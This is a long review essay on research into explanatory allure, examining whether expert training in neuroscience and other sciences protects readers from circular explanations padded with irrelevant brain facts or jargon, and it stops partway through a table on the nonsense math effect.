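# Does expert training protect readers from appealing but empty explanations?

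## What explanatory allure is and what protection from it would mean

Explanatory allure is the increase in an explanation's perceived quality caused by features that add nothing to its logic or evidence, such as an unnecessary technical term or an irrelevant fact about the brain. Psychologists study it by giving people short explanations of scientific findings and asking how satisfying each one is. Much of this research goes back to *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), for which Deena Skolnick Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues wrote four explanations for each of 18 psychology findings.

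One of the 18 is the "curse of knowledge". Researchers drew up a list of facts that about half of people know. Subjects marked the facts they knew, then estimated how many other people would know them. They guessed too high for facts they knew themselves. Somebody who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it, when the true figure is 50%. The table paraphrases the four explanations for this error from the slightly edited version in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, by Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024).

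| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without brain sentence** | People struggle to take up someone else's viewpoint, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| **With brain sentence** | Brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People struggle to take up someone else's viewpoint, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

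The good explanation gives a cause. The circular one restates the finding: people misjudge what others know because they misjudge what others know. Adding the brain scans changes neither explanation, because all thinking happens somewhere in the brain, and knowing where this thinking happens doesn't explain why people overestimate what others know. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) reports that expert neuroscientists agreed that the jargon in the 2008 materials did not explain the findings. The jargon mostly restated part of the description in brain vocabulary. It still raised the ratings of circular explanations among novices and students, but not among neuroscience experts, which raises the question of whether expert training protects readers.

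### Feeling that one understands

The raters report explanatory satisfaction, meaning how good or complete an explanation feels. This differs from understanding, which Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats as an ability. A person who understands something can work out what would have happened under different conditions, can often predict or control it, and in science can also state the principles involved. If the curse of knowledge comes from trouble switching viewpoint, as in the good explanation, a reader can infer that anything that helps people switch should reduce the error. A reader of the circular explanation can infer nothing new, however satisfying it feels.

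Even a correct prediction can fail this test. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton correctly worked out in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable, but then gave a verbal reason that would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the problem.

The sense of understanding is a feeling that sometimes accompanies the ability. Ylikoski grants that it is useful, since it helps people decide when to stop looking for more information, and full understanding of almost anything would take far too long. But it is sometimes wrong. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, even though it drives people's judgments of what is plausible. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and hindsight.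 Ylikoski thinks the evidence for a general overconfidence bias is too contested to support that argument, and relies instead on experiments specifically about explanation.

Direct evidence shows that the feeling and the ability are only loosely connected. In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) gave people real questions and answers from books ("Why do some stars explode?") and measured how satisfied they were, how much they thought they had learned, and how much they had actually learned. Satisfaction was closely related to perceived learning but only weakly related to scores on multiple-choice and recall tests. One of the five studies also looked at irrelevant detail from a more basic science, and readers' belief that they had learned something fully accounted for their preference for that detail. So a satisfaction rating mostly reflects what readers believe about their own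 learning, and training could change that belief without changing the learning, or the reverse.

### Where the feeling comes from

Part of explanatory allure comes from processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text or statement. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, reviews evidence that people notice this ease but are bad at telling what produced it. For example, readers who get exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expect the exercise itself to be harder. Fluency has some value as a cue, because coherent and familiar material is easier to read. But clear print and earlier exposure to a claim also make reading easier, and the feeling of ease doesn't show which of these caused it.

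Fluency can't fully explain this allure, though, because jargon usually makes a text harder to read. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation of why some candy sparks when crushed was, in effect, that crushing it can produce light. When Cruz and Lombrozo reworded it in terms of colliding "charged leptons", readers found it less comprehensible but more satisfying. Jargon raised satisfaction only for circular explanations. When an explanation already gave every step from cause to effect, adding jargon did not make it more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less so. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume the unfamiliar term fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so readers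 can't have been relying on what the terms meant.

Brain facts in a psychological explanation are an example of reductive information, which is detail from a more basic science. Psychologists who study it order the sciences from social science at the top down through psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Drawing on a more basic science is often good science, but the added detail is a problem when it only renames what the explanation already contained, as when "how people process faces" becomes a statement about the brain's fusiform face area. Weisberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which irrelevant language from the next science down improved ratings of explanations across six sciences, with the strongest effect for neuroscience in psychology.

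It is unclear how robust the wider effect is. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025), whose co-authors include May Lonergan and Claire Nagel, reports three preregistered online experiments that failed to reproduce it. The neuroscience version has stronger support. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. If irrelevant detail barely sways novices, training can reduce the effect only slightly, and that reduction will be hard to detect.

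The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain. It occurs even with simple objects such as zips and can openers. People judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. One likely reason, described in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a thing with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio works.

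### Resistance, discrimination and calibration

"Protection" could mean at least three different improvements, and studies of experts don't all measure the same one.

- **Resistance** is a small or absent change in a reader's rating when irrelevant detail is added. The measure is the rating with the detail minus the rating without it, and a resistant reader scores near zero.
- **Discrimination** is the gap between ratings of good and of bad explanations: good minus bad.
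- **Calibration** is the match between how well people think they understand something and how well they do. The usual measure is self-rated understanding before trying to explain the thing, minus the same rating afterwards. A large drop means the reader started out too confident.

Väth and colleagues describe a class at Göttingen in which 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates each rated one of the four versions of the curse-of-knowledge item between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the brain sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating by 0.55, from 0.83 to 0.28, and raised the circular one's by only 0.11, from −0.04 to 0.07. The gap between the good and circular explanations therefore shrank from 0.87 to 0.21. Väth and colleagues fitted no statistical model to these ratings, and student cohorts varied a good deal, but the averages illustrate how irrelevant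 detail can narrow the gap between good and bad explanations while barely raising ratings of the bad one.

A negative score also needs interpreting. These students marked the good explanation down for its padding, which is certainly not allure. Whether they were mistaken depends on how one reads the brain sentence. It claims that the curse happens *because of* certain circuits, and a reader who takes that as a failed attempt to give a cause has some reason to deduct points.

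Calibration is the hardest of these to measure well. *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, by Meyers, Budge and colleagues (2023), reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If so, a drop in self-ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence rather than, as the standard interpretation holds, the discovery of specific gaps in knowledge. Comparing people's self-assessments with an outside standard helps. In their last experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to predict how highly others would rate their explanations, then compared the predictions with the actual ratings. Calibration was worst among people who had read an explanation with jargon and then failed to reproduce the jargon in their own.

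A reader can do well on one measure and badly on the others. Someone who rates every explanation zero has perfect resistance but no discrimination. Someone who adds a point for every brain scan has poor resistance, but might still discriminate well by rating each good explanation two points above its circular version. Someone who knows nothing about brains, and knows it, is well calibrated but may still be swayed by a mention of the frontal lobes. The concern with specialists is that they might resist well but be poorly calibrated, immediately spotting a sentence that adds nothing to an explanation but wrongly feeling sure that they could supply the real mechanism.

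### What a study has to show

Suppose irrelevant detail raises ratings significantly among novices and not among experts. That isn't yet evidence of protection. The 2008 paper tested its groups in separate experiments, with 81 novices, 22 students and 48 experts, and in general an effect can reach significance in a larger group and miss it in a smaller one while being the same size in both. The claim that expertise protects is a claim about a difference between two differences, on the same items:

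(novices' rating with detail − without) − (experts' rating with detail − without) > 0

Statisticians call this an interaction. Estimating one as precisely as the average effect of the detail takes four times as many readers, even if half of them are experts. If experts are scarce, their number limits the precision, and adding another thousand novices hardly helps. Both groups have to rate the same items because items differ so much. In an online study that Väth and colleagues ran alongside the classroom work, ratings varied from one finding to another by about as much as they varied between good and circular explanations.

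That online study did test the interaction. It had 430 participants, well short of the 1,000 planned, and placed them on a six-step scale of expertise, from no high school diploma to postdocs and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Each participant rated up to four explanations. The effect of the brain sentence shrank as expertise rose (p < 0.001), and at the top of the scale it turned negative for circular explanations. Resistance therefore rose with expertise, but discrimination showed no significant rise. Participants at every level preferred good explanations to circular ones, by a surprisingly small margin, and some experts with years in academia gave circular explanations two or three points out of a possible three. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or a post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in discrimination, though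 it should have detected the large one that most people would expect from experts.

Even a clean result of this kind has two limits. Nobody assigns people at random to doctoral programmes, and those who finish one may have been less easily swayed by empty explanations from the start. The six-step scale also mixes different sorts of education. Its lower steps record general schooling, the fourth is a degree in natural sciences, and only the top two involve neuroscience. The model fitted a straight line through all six, so the result doesn't show which sort of education mattered.

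### Which training?

Domain training is formal study or professional practice in the field an explanation belongs to. It differs from training in another science and from general training in argument, such as philosophers receive. Each kind of training could plausibly protect a reader in a different way.

A neuroscientist can judge how much a claim about frontal lobe circuits explains. (The curse of knowledge is strictly a topic in psychology, but the padding comes from neuroscience, so "the field at issue" could mean either.) A chemist lacks that knowledge but has seen many successful explanations that appeal to a more basic level, and may recognise one that fails. The same experience may instead have taught the chemist to trust such explanations, in which case scientific training in another field could make things worse. Psychologists use the word "transfer" for carrying a protection over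 from one field to another. Shiffrin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that transfer comes easily: each specialty develops terminology and knowledge that circulate mainly among its own members.

Catching circularity takes no knowledge of neuroscience, so a philosopher should be good at it, but laypeople already catch it when the wording is plain. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon interfered later, when readers had to decide whether an unfamiliar term filled the gap they had noticed. Readers can't determine by logic alone whether "base excision repair mechanisms" connect scented candles to bladder cancer, but knowledge of the field might help. A habit of asking the next question might also help, because readers were less satisfied with jargon-filled circular explanations after trying to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. General training could therefore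 protect readers if it leads them to do this without prompting.

To separate these possibilities, a study needs people with each kind of training to judge explanations from several fields. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited such a group for *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), with 580 people who had graduate-level training in one of six sciences or in philosophy.

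The same distinctions apply to alignment arguments, which concern whether advanced AI systems will pursue the goals their makers intend, and what follows if they do not. These arguments combine claims about how machine learning systems learn with claims about goals, rational choice and probability. So both machine learning researchers and philosophers judge them, and each group is trained in only part of the material.

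## How field knowledge exposes irrelevant detail

Irrelevant detail persuades lay readers partly because they cannot check it. Cruz and Lombrozo traced how this happens by asking people to rate both the gaps in an explanation and their satisfaction with it. One question was why food waste in landfills increases greenhouse gas emissions. The circular answer was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases. A second version named the transformations in brackets as "hydrolysis and acidogenesis".

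The plain version doesn't describe the transformations or explain why they give off gas. The second version puts two unfamiliar terms where that information should be, and readers thought the terms supplied it. In an experiment with 1,014 people, adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. Readers also perceived fewer gaps in the explanations, which accounted for a little over half of the gain. With invented words such as "dryholysis", it accounted for all of the gain that the analysis could detect.

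Trust in the writer's expertise can't explain the pattern on its own. Jargon made the writer seem more expert even when the explanation was complete, but it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo also point out that the lay reader need not be irrational. Someone who has never studied chemistry can reasonably suppose that a chemist could explain what acidogenesis does, and can treat the word as a placeholder for that knowledge. But this reader can't tell whether the knowledge exists.

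### What a trained reader can check

All of these participants were laypeople, so any account of what trained readers do differently is an inference. Cruz and Lombrozo cautiously infer that the effect probably depends on readers assuming the jargon is legitimate and relevant, and that better-informed readers might question that assumption.

The simplest check is whether the term means anything. A chemist knows there is no such process as dryholysis. If the term is real, the reader can recall what it does and ask whether it connects the cause to the effect. One of the circular explanations was that burning scented candles causes "base excision repair changes" in bladder cells, leading to cancer. Cells use base excision repair to mend damaged DNA, so a biologist will want to know what damaged the DNA and how that made the cells multiply. In Cruz and Lombrozo's complete version, the candles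 release aromatic hydrocarbons, which attach to DNA and damage it, and the cells then replicate without control. A reader who knows roughly what the complete version should contain can see how much of it the circular one leaves out.

A neuroscientist reading the brain sentence in the curse-of-knowledge item knows that the frontal lobes take part in many tasks, so their involvement rules out hardly any explanation of why people overestimate what others know. The neuroscientist also knows that a scan records activity during a task, which doesn't establish that the activity causes the mistake. A layperson could raise the second objection, but only after learning what a scan measures.

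Field knowledge could also make experts more accepting of explanations that leave out steps. A biologist who reads "base excision repair" may be able to supply the missing steps from memory. But no amount of knowledge about the frontal lobes will explain the curse of knowledge. Experts should therefore resist irrelevant terms more reliably than relevant but unexplained ones. The two main comparisons of novices with neuroscience experts used irrelevant brain sentences, so they tested the case that should be easier for experts.

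### Novices and experts on the same explanations

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2008, asking readers to rate explanations from −3 to 3. According to Väth and colleagues, every novice and expert judged both good and circular explanations, but some readers saw all of them with a sentence about the brain and the others saw all of them without one.

| Average rating | 81 novices | 48 experts |
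|---|---|---|
| Good explanation, plain | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Good explanation, with brain sentence | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| *Change due to brain sentence* | *+0.04* | *−0.63* |
| Circular explanation, plain | −0.73 | −1.07 |
| Circular explanation, with brain sentence | 0.16 | −0.87 |
| *Change due to brain sentence* | *+0.89* | *+0.20* |
| Gap between good and circular, plain | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| Gap between good and circular, with brain sentence | 0.74 | 0.65 |

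Most citations of this study refer to its results on circular explanations. The brain sentence raised novices' ratings of these explanations by 0.89 points, from clearly unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. It raised experts' ratings by 0.20 points, which was not statistically significant. Experts therefore showed the hoped-for resistance to the brain sentence when the explanation was circular.

The pattern reversed for good explanations. The brain sentence barely changed novices' ratings but lowered experts' ratings by 0.63 points. If resistance means a change near zero, novices were more resistant than experts for these explanations.

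Discrimination did not improve at all. The brain sentence cut the novices' gap between good and circular explanations by 0.85 points and the experts' gap by 0.83. It did so for opposite reasons: novices raised the circular explanations, and experts lowered the good ones. The experts didn't start from a wider gap either. A little algebra shows how resistance can change so much without any change in discrimination:

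loss of discrimination = (change in circular rating) − (change in good rating)

Experts valued the brain sentence less than novices did, by 0.69 points in circular explanations and 0.67 in good ones. These differences are nearly equal, so they almost cancel out in the subtraction.

That calculation assumes that both explanations are padded or neither is. Suppose instead that a reader compares a plain good explanation with a padded circular one. Novices preferred the good one by 0.70 points (0.86 − 0.16), and experts by 1.28 (0.41 + 0.87). If the good explanation is padded and the circular one is plain, the gap is 1.63 points for novices and only 0.85 for experts. Whether experts' resistance to padding leads to better choices therefore depends on where the padding occurs. Experts will choose better than novices if writers mostly use padding to cover a missing cause, but they lose part of that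 advantage in a field where sound explanations also include superfluous brain facts.

### Was the experts' penalty correct?

The 0.63-point deduction is defensible because the brain sentence claims a cause that the scans described don't support. Adding an unsupported claim to a sound explanation makes the whole passage worse. A journal referee would ask the writer to remove such a claim, and this wouldn't be seen as bias.

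But the padded version still contains the real cause, so its readers can work out everything that readers of the plain version can, including that help with switching viewpoints should reduce the error. Yet the experts rated padded good explanations at −0.22, on the unsatisfying side of the scale. They were also inconsistent in penalizing unsupported claims about the frontal lobes. Such a claim is just as unsupported in a circular explanation, but the experts did not lower their ratings for it there, even though those ratings averaged −1.07 and could have fallen almost two more points.

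The wording of the materials may explain some of this. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) noticed that the brain sentence added in the 2008 materials also changed the structure of the explanations. In the plain circular explanation of the curse of knowledge, the restatement comes straight after "because", so the circularity is obvious. In the padded version, the frontal lobes come after "because" and the restatement follows in a separate sentence, where it is easier to miss. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues made this point about circular explanations, but the same edit should damage good ones, because it moves the real cause and puts an irrelevant fact where a reader expects it. An expert who marks down the padded version of a good explanation may be reacting to worse writing.

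If so, novices may have reacted to it too, but the appeal of the brain sentence made up the loss. That would explain why their ratings of good explanations showed almost no change. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues rewrote the items so that the brain sentence came at the end, after an intact explanation. In their first experiment, with 91 students, it raised ratings by 0.88 points on average, and ratings rose for both good and circular explanations. Neither their four experiments nor the online study by Väth and colleagues showed that the padding narrowed the gap between good and circular explanations. The way the 2008 texts were written probably caused some of the lost discrimination in that study's table, for both novices and experts.

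Experts' resistance to irrelevant information can't come entirely from reading it after the explanation. *The seductive allure effect extends from neuroscientific to psychoanalytic explanations* (2022) reports that 109 Turkish medical students also read it in that order, and that it helped circular explanations more than good ones.

Readers who aren't neuroscientists can also impose the penalty, as the Göttingen undergraduates did on the curse-of-knowledge item. Their average dropped by about 0.55 points, from 0.83 to 0.28. (Väth and colleagues also print 1.56 and 1.00 for the same class, probably because of swapped labels, but the drop is about the same.) This was only one item, but it means that imposing the penalty doesn't prove a reader has expert knowledge.

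Experts' lower ratings of the padded version seem reasonable as a grade for the passage but mistaken as a judgement of whether it gives the cause. Readers rated how satisfying the explanation was, so they could have been judging either. A study could separate the two by asking experts to mark the words that give the cause, then checking whether they still find them in the padded version.

### How much training it takes

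The 2008 paper also reports on 22 students tested before and after a cognitive neuroscience course. Like the novices, the students rated circular explanations higher when they included the brain sentence, and taking the course did not detectably change this. With so few students, a small improvement could have gone undetected, but not one that brought them close to the experts.

Results from larger groups of students suggest the same. In three of their experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues recruited students from an introductory psychology class and from a more advanced course in physiological psychology, the study of the biological basis of behaviour. The advanced students, 80 in total, responded to irrelevant brain information much as the beginners did. The Turkish medical students had a basic knowledge of psychiatry and clinical neuroscience, yet the brain information raised their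 ratings of both good and circular explanations.

A plausible reason is that early courses mostly teach the names of brain regions and what they are associated with. A student who has just learned that the frontal lobes contribute to self-knowledge will recognise that statement as true. Seeing that it doesn't help explain an error takes some experience with useful brain findings, which students probably gain later, by doing research or watching other people's explanations fail. None of these studies tested this account.

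The medical students also rated explanations followed by irrelevant psychoanalytic information. It raised their ratings of circular explanations about as much as the brain information did, and left their ratings of good ones unchanged. Psychoanalysis still has an important role in psychiatric training in Turkey, so training may teach students which kinds of explanation carry authority before it teaches them to judge the explanations. This is only a possibility, because the study had no comparison group from a country where psychoanalysis has less standing.

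### Expertise on a six-step scale

The online study by Väth and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the level of expertise at which brain information loses its appeal. They had preregistered the predictions that expertise would weaken the effect of the brain sentence and help readers distinguish more sharply between good and circular explanations. Only the first prediction held. Their final statistical model therefore includes an effect of explanation quality that is the same at all levels of expertise and an effect of the brain sentence that changes with expertise.

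The model estimates how each feature changes the odds that a rating lands above any given point on the scale. Its coefficients are logarithms of those odds. For explanation quality the coefficient is 0.699, which means that having a real cause doubled the odds. For the brain sentence it is 0.326 at average expertise, and it falls by 0.446 for each standard deviation of expertise. The average level was 2.223 on the scale from 0 to 5 and the standard deviation was 1.454, so at level *L*:

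effect of brain sentence = 0.326 − 0.446 × (*L* − 2.223) / 1.454

Setting this to zero gives *L* ≈ 3.3. The table applies the formula to each level.

| Level | Expertise | People | Effect on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| 1 | High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| 2 | General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| 3 | Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
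| 4 | PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| 5 | Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

For people with a high school diploma and no degree, an irrelevant sentence about the brain doubled the odds that they would favor an explanation, as did an actual cause. The irrelevant sentence helped only slightly among science graduates, and it made people with a doctorate or higher less likely to favor the explanation.

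A note under the paper's table of coefficients almost certainly gives the wrong reference category for the brain sentence, "present". If the note were right, the coefficients would describe the effect of removing the sentence, and experts would be the ones who liked it. The text and graphs show the opposite, which matches the 2008 results. The zero point is 3.3 either way, because reversing the sign of both coefficients doesn't move it.

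The estimate is less precise than its decimal suggests. Based on the paper's standard errors, and assuming the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the zero point could lie anywhere from about 2.5 to 4. A bigger worry is that the model fits a straight line, which would show a gradual decline even if the effect stayed the same until the doctorate and then vanished at once. The finding that students learned nothing useful from a neuroscience course fits a sudden drop slightly better than a gradual decline.

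The average gap between ratings of good and circular explanations was only 0.69 points (0.89 against 0.20), compared with 1.16 among the novices in the 2008 study. Readers with more expertise gave lower ratings to both good and circular explanations, marking plain ones down slightly and padded ones much more.

Experts may have had a defensible reason for rating the "good" explanations low. These are mostly the ones researchers actually give for the findings, shortened to a sentence or two. To a novice, trouble with switching viewpoints is an adequate cause. A specialist may know of competing accounts, or may think the sentence leaves open why switching is hard. The specialist's low rating then reflects a higher standard, but it still narrows the measured gap between good and bad explanations. A higher standard can't excuse the experts who gave two or three points to a circular explanation,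 because such an explanation only restates the finding and gives no cause.

### How large the effect is in laypeople

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, Bennett and McLaughlin's *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (2023), which included 13,088 participants, not the 13,800 that Väth and colleagues give. The average effect of neuroscience information was 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), which is probably about half a point or a little less on the seven-point scales common in this research.

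The results behind this average vary widely. Bennett and McLaughlin's prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.72, so some set-ups should produce no effect or a slightly negative one. They also found signs of publication bias, which would mean the true average is smaller. Effects were larger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience, and when the neuroscience came as text instead of brain images. They were also larger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. The studies of experts therefore rely on a measure, satisfaction ratings, that is especially likely to show an effect. Someone who finds an explanation satisfying hasn't necessarily accepted its conclusion, so the protection experts show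 may apply more to how satisfying they find an explanation than to whether they believe it.

An effect of 0.25 is hard to study in experts. If expertise removed it completely and each person gave one rating, a study would need about 500 people in each of four groups (novices and experts, with and without the brain sentence) to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 1,000 of them would have to be experts. Collecting many ratings from each person reduces the number considerably, but 48 experts divided between two conditions would still be too few for a precise answer. Even the 580 people with graduate training in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* were spread across seven fields. The 0.7-point difference between novices and experts in the 2008 study may be an overestimate, because small studies that find significant differences tend to exaggerate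 them.

### What else separates experts from novices

Neuroscientists differ from novices in more than their knowledge of the brain. In *Critiquing a Classic*, a blog post on the 2008 paper, Neuroskeptic points out that the novices and the students had a mean age of 20 and the experts 27, and that the paper is unclear about who the novices were and how the researchers found them. The groups may have differed in education, intelligence, interests or values, and any of these could have produced the result. A mean age of 27 also suggests that many of the experts were early in their careers.

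The online study has a similar problem. Väth and colleagues distributed a link through social media, email lists and websites, and participants reported their own level of expertise. Participants were 16 to 83 years old, and some of the 37 without a high school diploma were presumably still at school. If so, the bottom of the scale reflects youth as well as lack of training. Väth and colleagues asked for age but left it out of the analysis. Their data are public, so another researcher could add age and check how much of the trend remains.

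Self-selection is harder to deal with, since future experts may have resisted empty explanations before any training. Of these comparisons, only the before-and-after test of the neuroscience course follows the same people through training, and it is also the one that found no change. One semester is a weak test of what a doctorate does, but the design that deals best with self-selection does not support the idea that training causes the protection. A study that followed doctoral students from their first year to their last would be more useful than another comparison of professors with the public.

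Experts might have had better general analytical ability even before their training. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues measured this ability in students with logic problems and with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In three of their four experiments, students who did better on at least one of these tests were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones. With one weak exception, students' scores were unrelated to how much the brain sentence swayed them. Experts, by contrast, resist the brain sentence more but are not clearly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. So experts probably do not resist irrelevant brain facts simply because they reason better in general.

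Finally, neither the 2008 study nor the online one gave experts any filler other than neuroscience. The padded explanations were longer than the plain ones, and Weisberg and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer explanations. Neuroskeptic suggested adding a "double psychology" condition, in which the extra material is more psychology. Without such a condition, one can't tell whether novices liked the neuroscience or the length, or whether experts objected to bad neuroscience or to any padding.

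Later work has largely settled that neuroscience makes explanations more appealing to novices even when length is accounted for. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* reports that length and neuroscience each raise satisfaction independently. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared brain information with social science information of similar length, and students rated the explanations with brain information 0.31 points higher. Prestige doesn't explain the difference either. In two further experiments, brain information beat irrelevant facts from genetics, physics, computer science and other natural sciences by 0.33 and 0.36 points, although the students thought nearly as highly of those fields as of neuroscience. A separate group judged the natural science sentences, read on their own, to be at least as good as the brain sentences. The researchers conclude that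 people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, so a fact about the brain seems relevant to a psychological question when a fact about DNA does not.

This result makes the missing control for experts more important. If laypeople are swayed because they believe that brain facts explain behaviour, neuroscientists may be less swayed because they know when those facts do explain it, which is knowledge of the field in the strict sense. But years of reviewing papers and cutting their own drafts may also have made experts impatient with superfluous sentences on any subject. Testing an irrelevant sentence about, say, family size could help distinguish these accounts. If experts are impatient with all superfluous detail, they would mark this sentence down as severely as one about the frontal lobes, and more severely than novices do. If they rely on their knowledge of the brain, they would differ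 from novices mainly on the sentence about the frontal lobes.

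## Whether protection carries over to other fields

Researchers can use padded explanations from several sciences to test whether experts resist irrelevant detail only when it comes from a field they know. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor wrote a set of these explanations and tried them on laypeople in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*.

### A ladder of sciences

The set covers all six sciences in the hierarchy from social science down to physics, where each is supposed to be most directly explainable by the one below it. Ammerman, writing for the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that the researchers based the order on which fields cite each other most, and quotes Hopkins as calling it "partly intuitive".

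Each science has four phenomena, and each phenomenon has a good and a bad explanation, both written with and without detail from the next more basic science. Physics has no more basic science to draw on, so its added detail concerns smaller particles or more basic forces. For example, "friction" is replaced with the vibration of molecules. The four versions of an item differ in length by at most four words, so length can't explain the results, though it might have in the 2008 study.

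One of the biology items is about anole lizards. Males bob their heads to attract females, but they also bob faster when another male turns up and no female is around. The good explanation is that males defend territory in the mating season and bob as a sign of aggression. The bad one is that males are looking for mates, notice the other males and bob more, which is common in the mating season. When the reductive detail is added, both explanations end with a sentence that links aggressive behaviour to testosterone and other hormones.

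The sentence about hormones is padding in the good explanation but arguably not in the bad one, which mentions mate-seeking and otherwise says nothing about aggression. There, the hormones hint that the bobbing is hostile, which is the right answer. Experts confirmed for Hopkins and colleagues that the added detail explained nothing beyond the plain version, and that may well be true for most items. But a biologist who prefers this bad explanation with the hormones hasn't been fooled, because they point toward the right answer.

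The raters were 147 online workers and 112 Pennsylvania undergraduates. Each rated 12 explanations, either all padded or all plain, on a scale from −3 to 3. Padded explanations averaged 1.26 and plain ones 1.04. In the statistical model, the difference was 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. That is a small effect, about a sixth of the 1.27-point difference between good and bad explanations.

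The effect reversed in social science, where adding psychology to explanations lowered their ratings from 1.13 to 0.90. Because every reader rated two items from each science, the other five sciences must have gained about 0.31 points on average to produce the overall figure. Psychology gained the most, 0.43, which leaves an average of roughly 0.28 for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. None of those four gains was statistically significant on its own. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that readers dislike explanations pitched at the level of the person, which would explain why ratings rose when psychology explanations mentioned the brain and fell when social science explanations mentioned psychology.

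Laypeople also seem to have a rough theory of which science explains which. In preliminary results from a follow-up, people choosing methods to investigate a phenomenon picked methods from its own science 46% of the time, from the next more basic science 37% of the time, and from elsewhere 17% of the time. A trained scientist could easily hold the same theory about every science except their own.

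There is slight evidence that general education helps. The undergraduates rated good explanations about the same as the online workers did (1.77 and 1.76) but rated bad ones lower (0.24 against 0.76). Hopkins and colleagues wonder whether an academic environment encourages scepticism. It may, but about 90% of the online workers had also been to college, and they were on average twice the students' age. Väth and colleagues add that in the journal article on this research, people with more scientific literacy or more science courses were better at telling good explanations from bad, though this doesn't show that they resisted the padding.

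### What a study of many kinds of expert can separate

Hopkins and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether training in a science protects people "for that science, or in general". In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, they tried to find out by studying 580 graduate-trained scientists and philosophers.

If protection comes from knowing the field, a chemist in such a study should resist padding in chemistry explanations but not in psychology ones, and philosophers should respond like laypeople to all of them. If scientific training in general protects readers, the chemist should resist padding in every field, and philosophers should still respond like laypeople. Most philosophers know none of these sciences in depth, so they would do well only if practice in analyzing arguments is enough.

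As with the curse of knowledge, though, "own field" could mean the field of the phenomenon or the field of the padding. A chemist knows the phenomenon when a chemistry item contains irrelevant physics, and knows the padding when a biology item contains irrelevant chemistry. These two kinds of knowledge might protect readers in different ways, because knowing the phenomenon gives them a good idea of what a complete explanation would contain, while knowing the padding lets them tell what it can explain.

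According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in the 2019 study gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 (standard deviation 1.56) and bad ones −0.66 (standard deviation 1.97). If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of those for bad explanations were above zero. These averages combine padded and plain explanations, familiar and unfamiliar sciences, and scientists and philosophers. They aren't broken down by field, so they don't show whether protection carries over to other fields.

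### An equation in the wrong abstract

Results by discipline exist for a different kind of padding, irrelevant mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American online workers with a master's degree or doctorate to rate the quality of the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, that presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

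The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it. The intervals are calculated from Eriksson's standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
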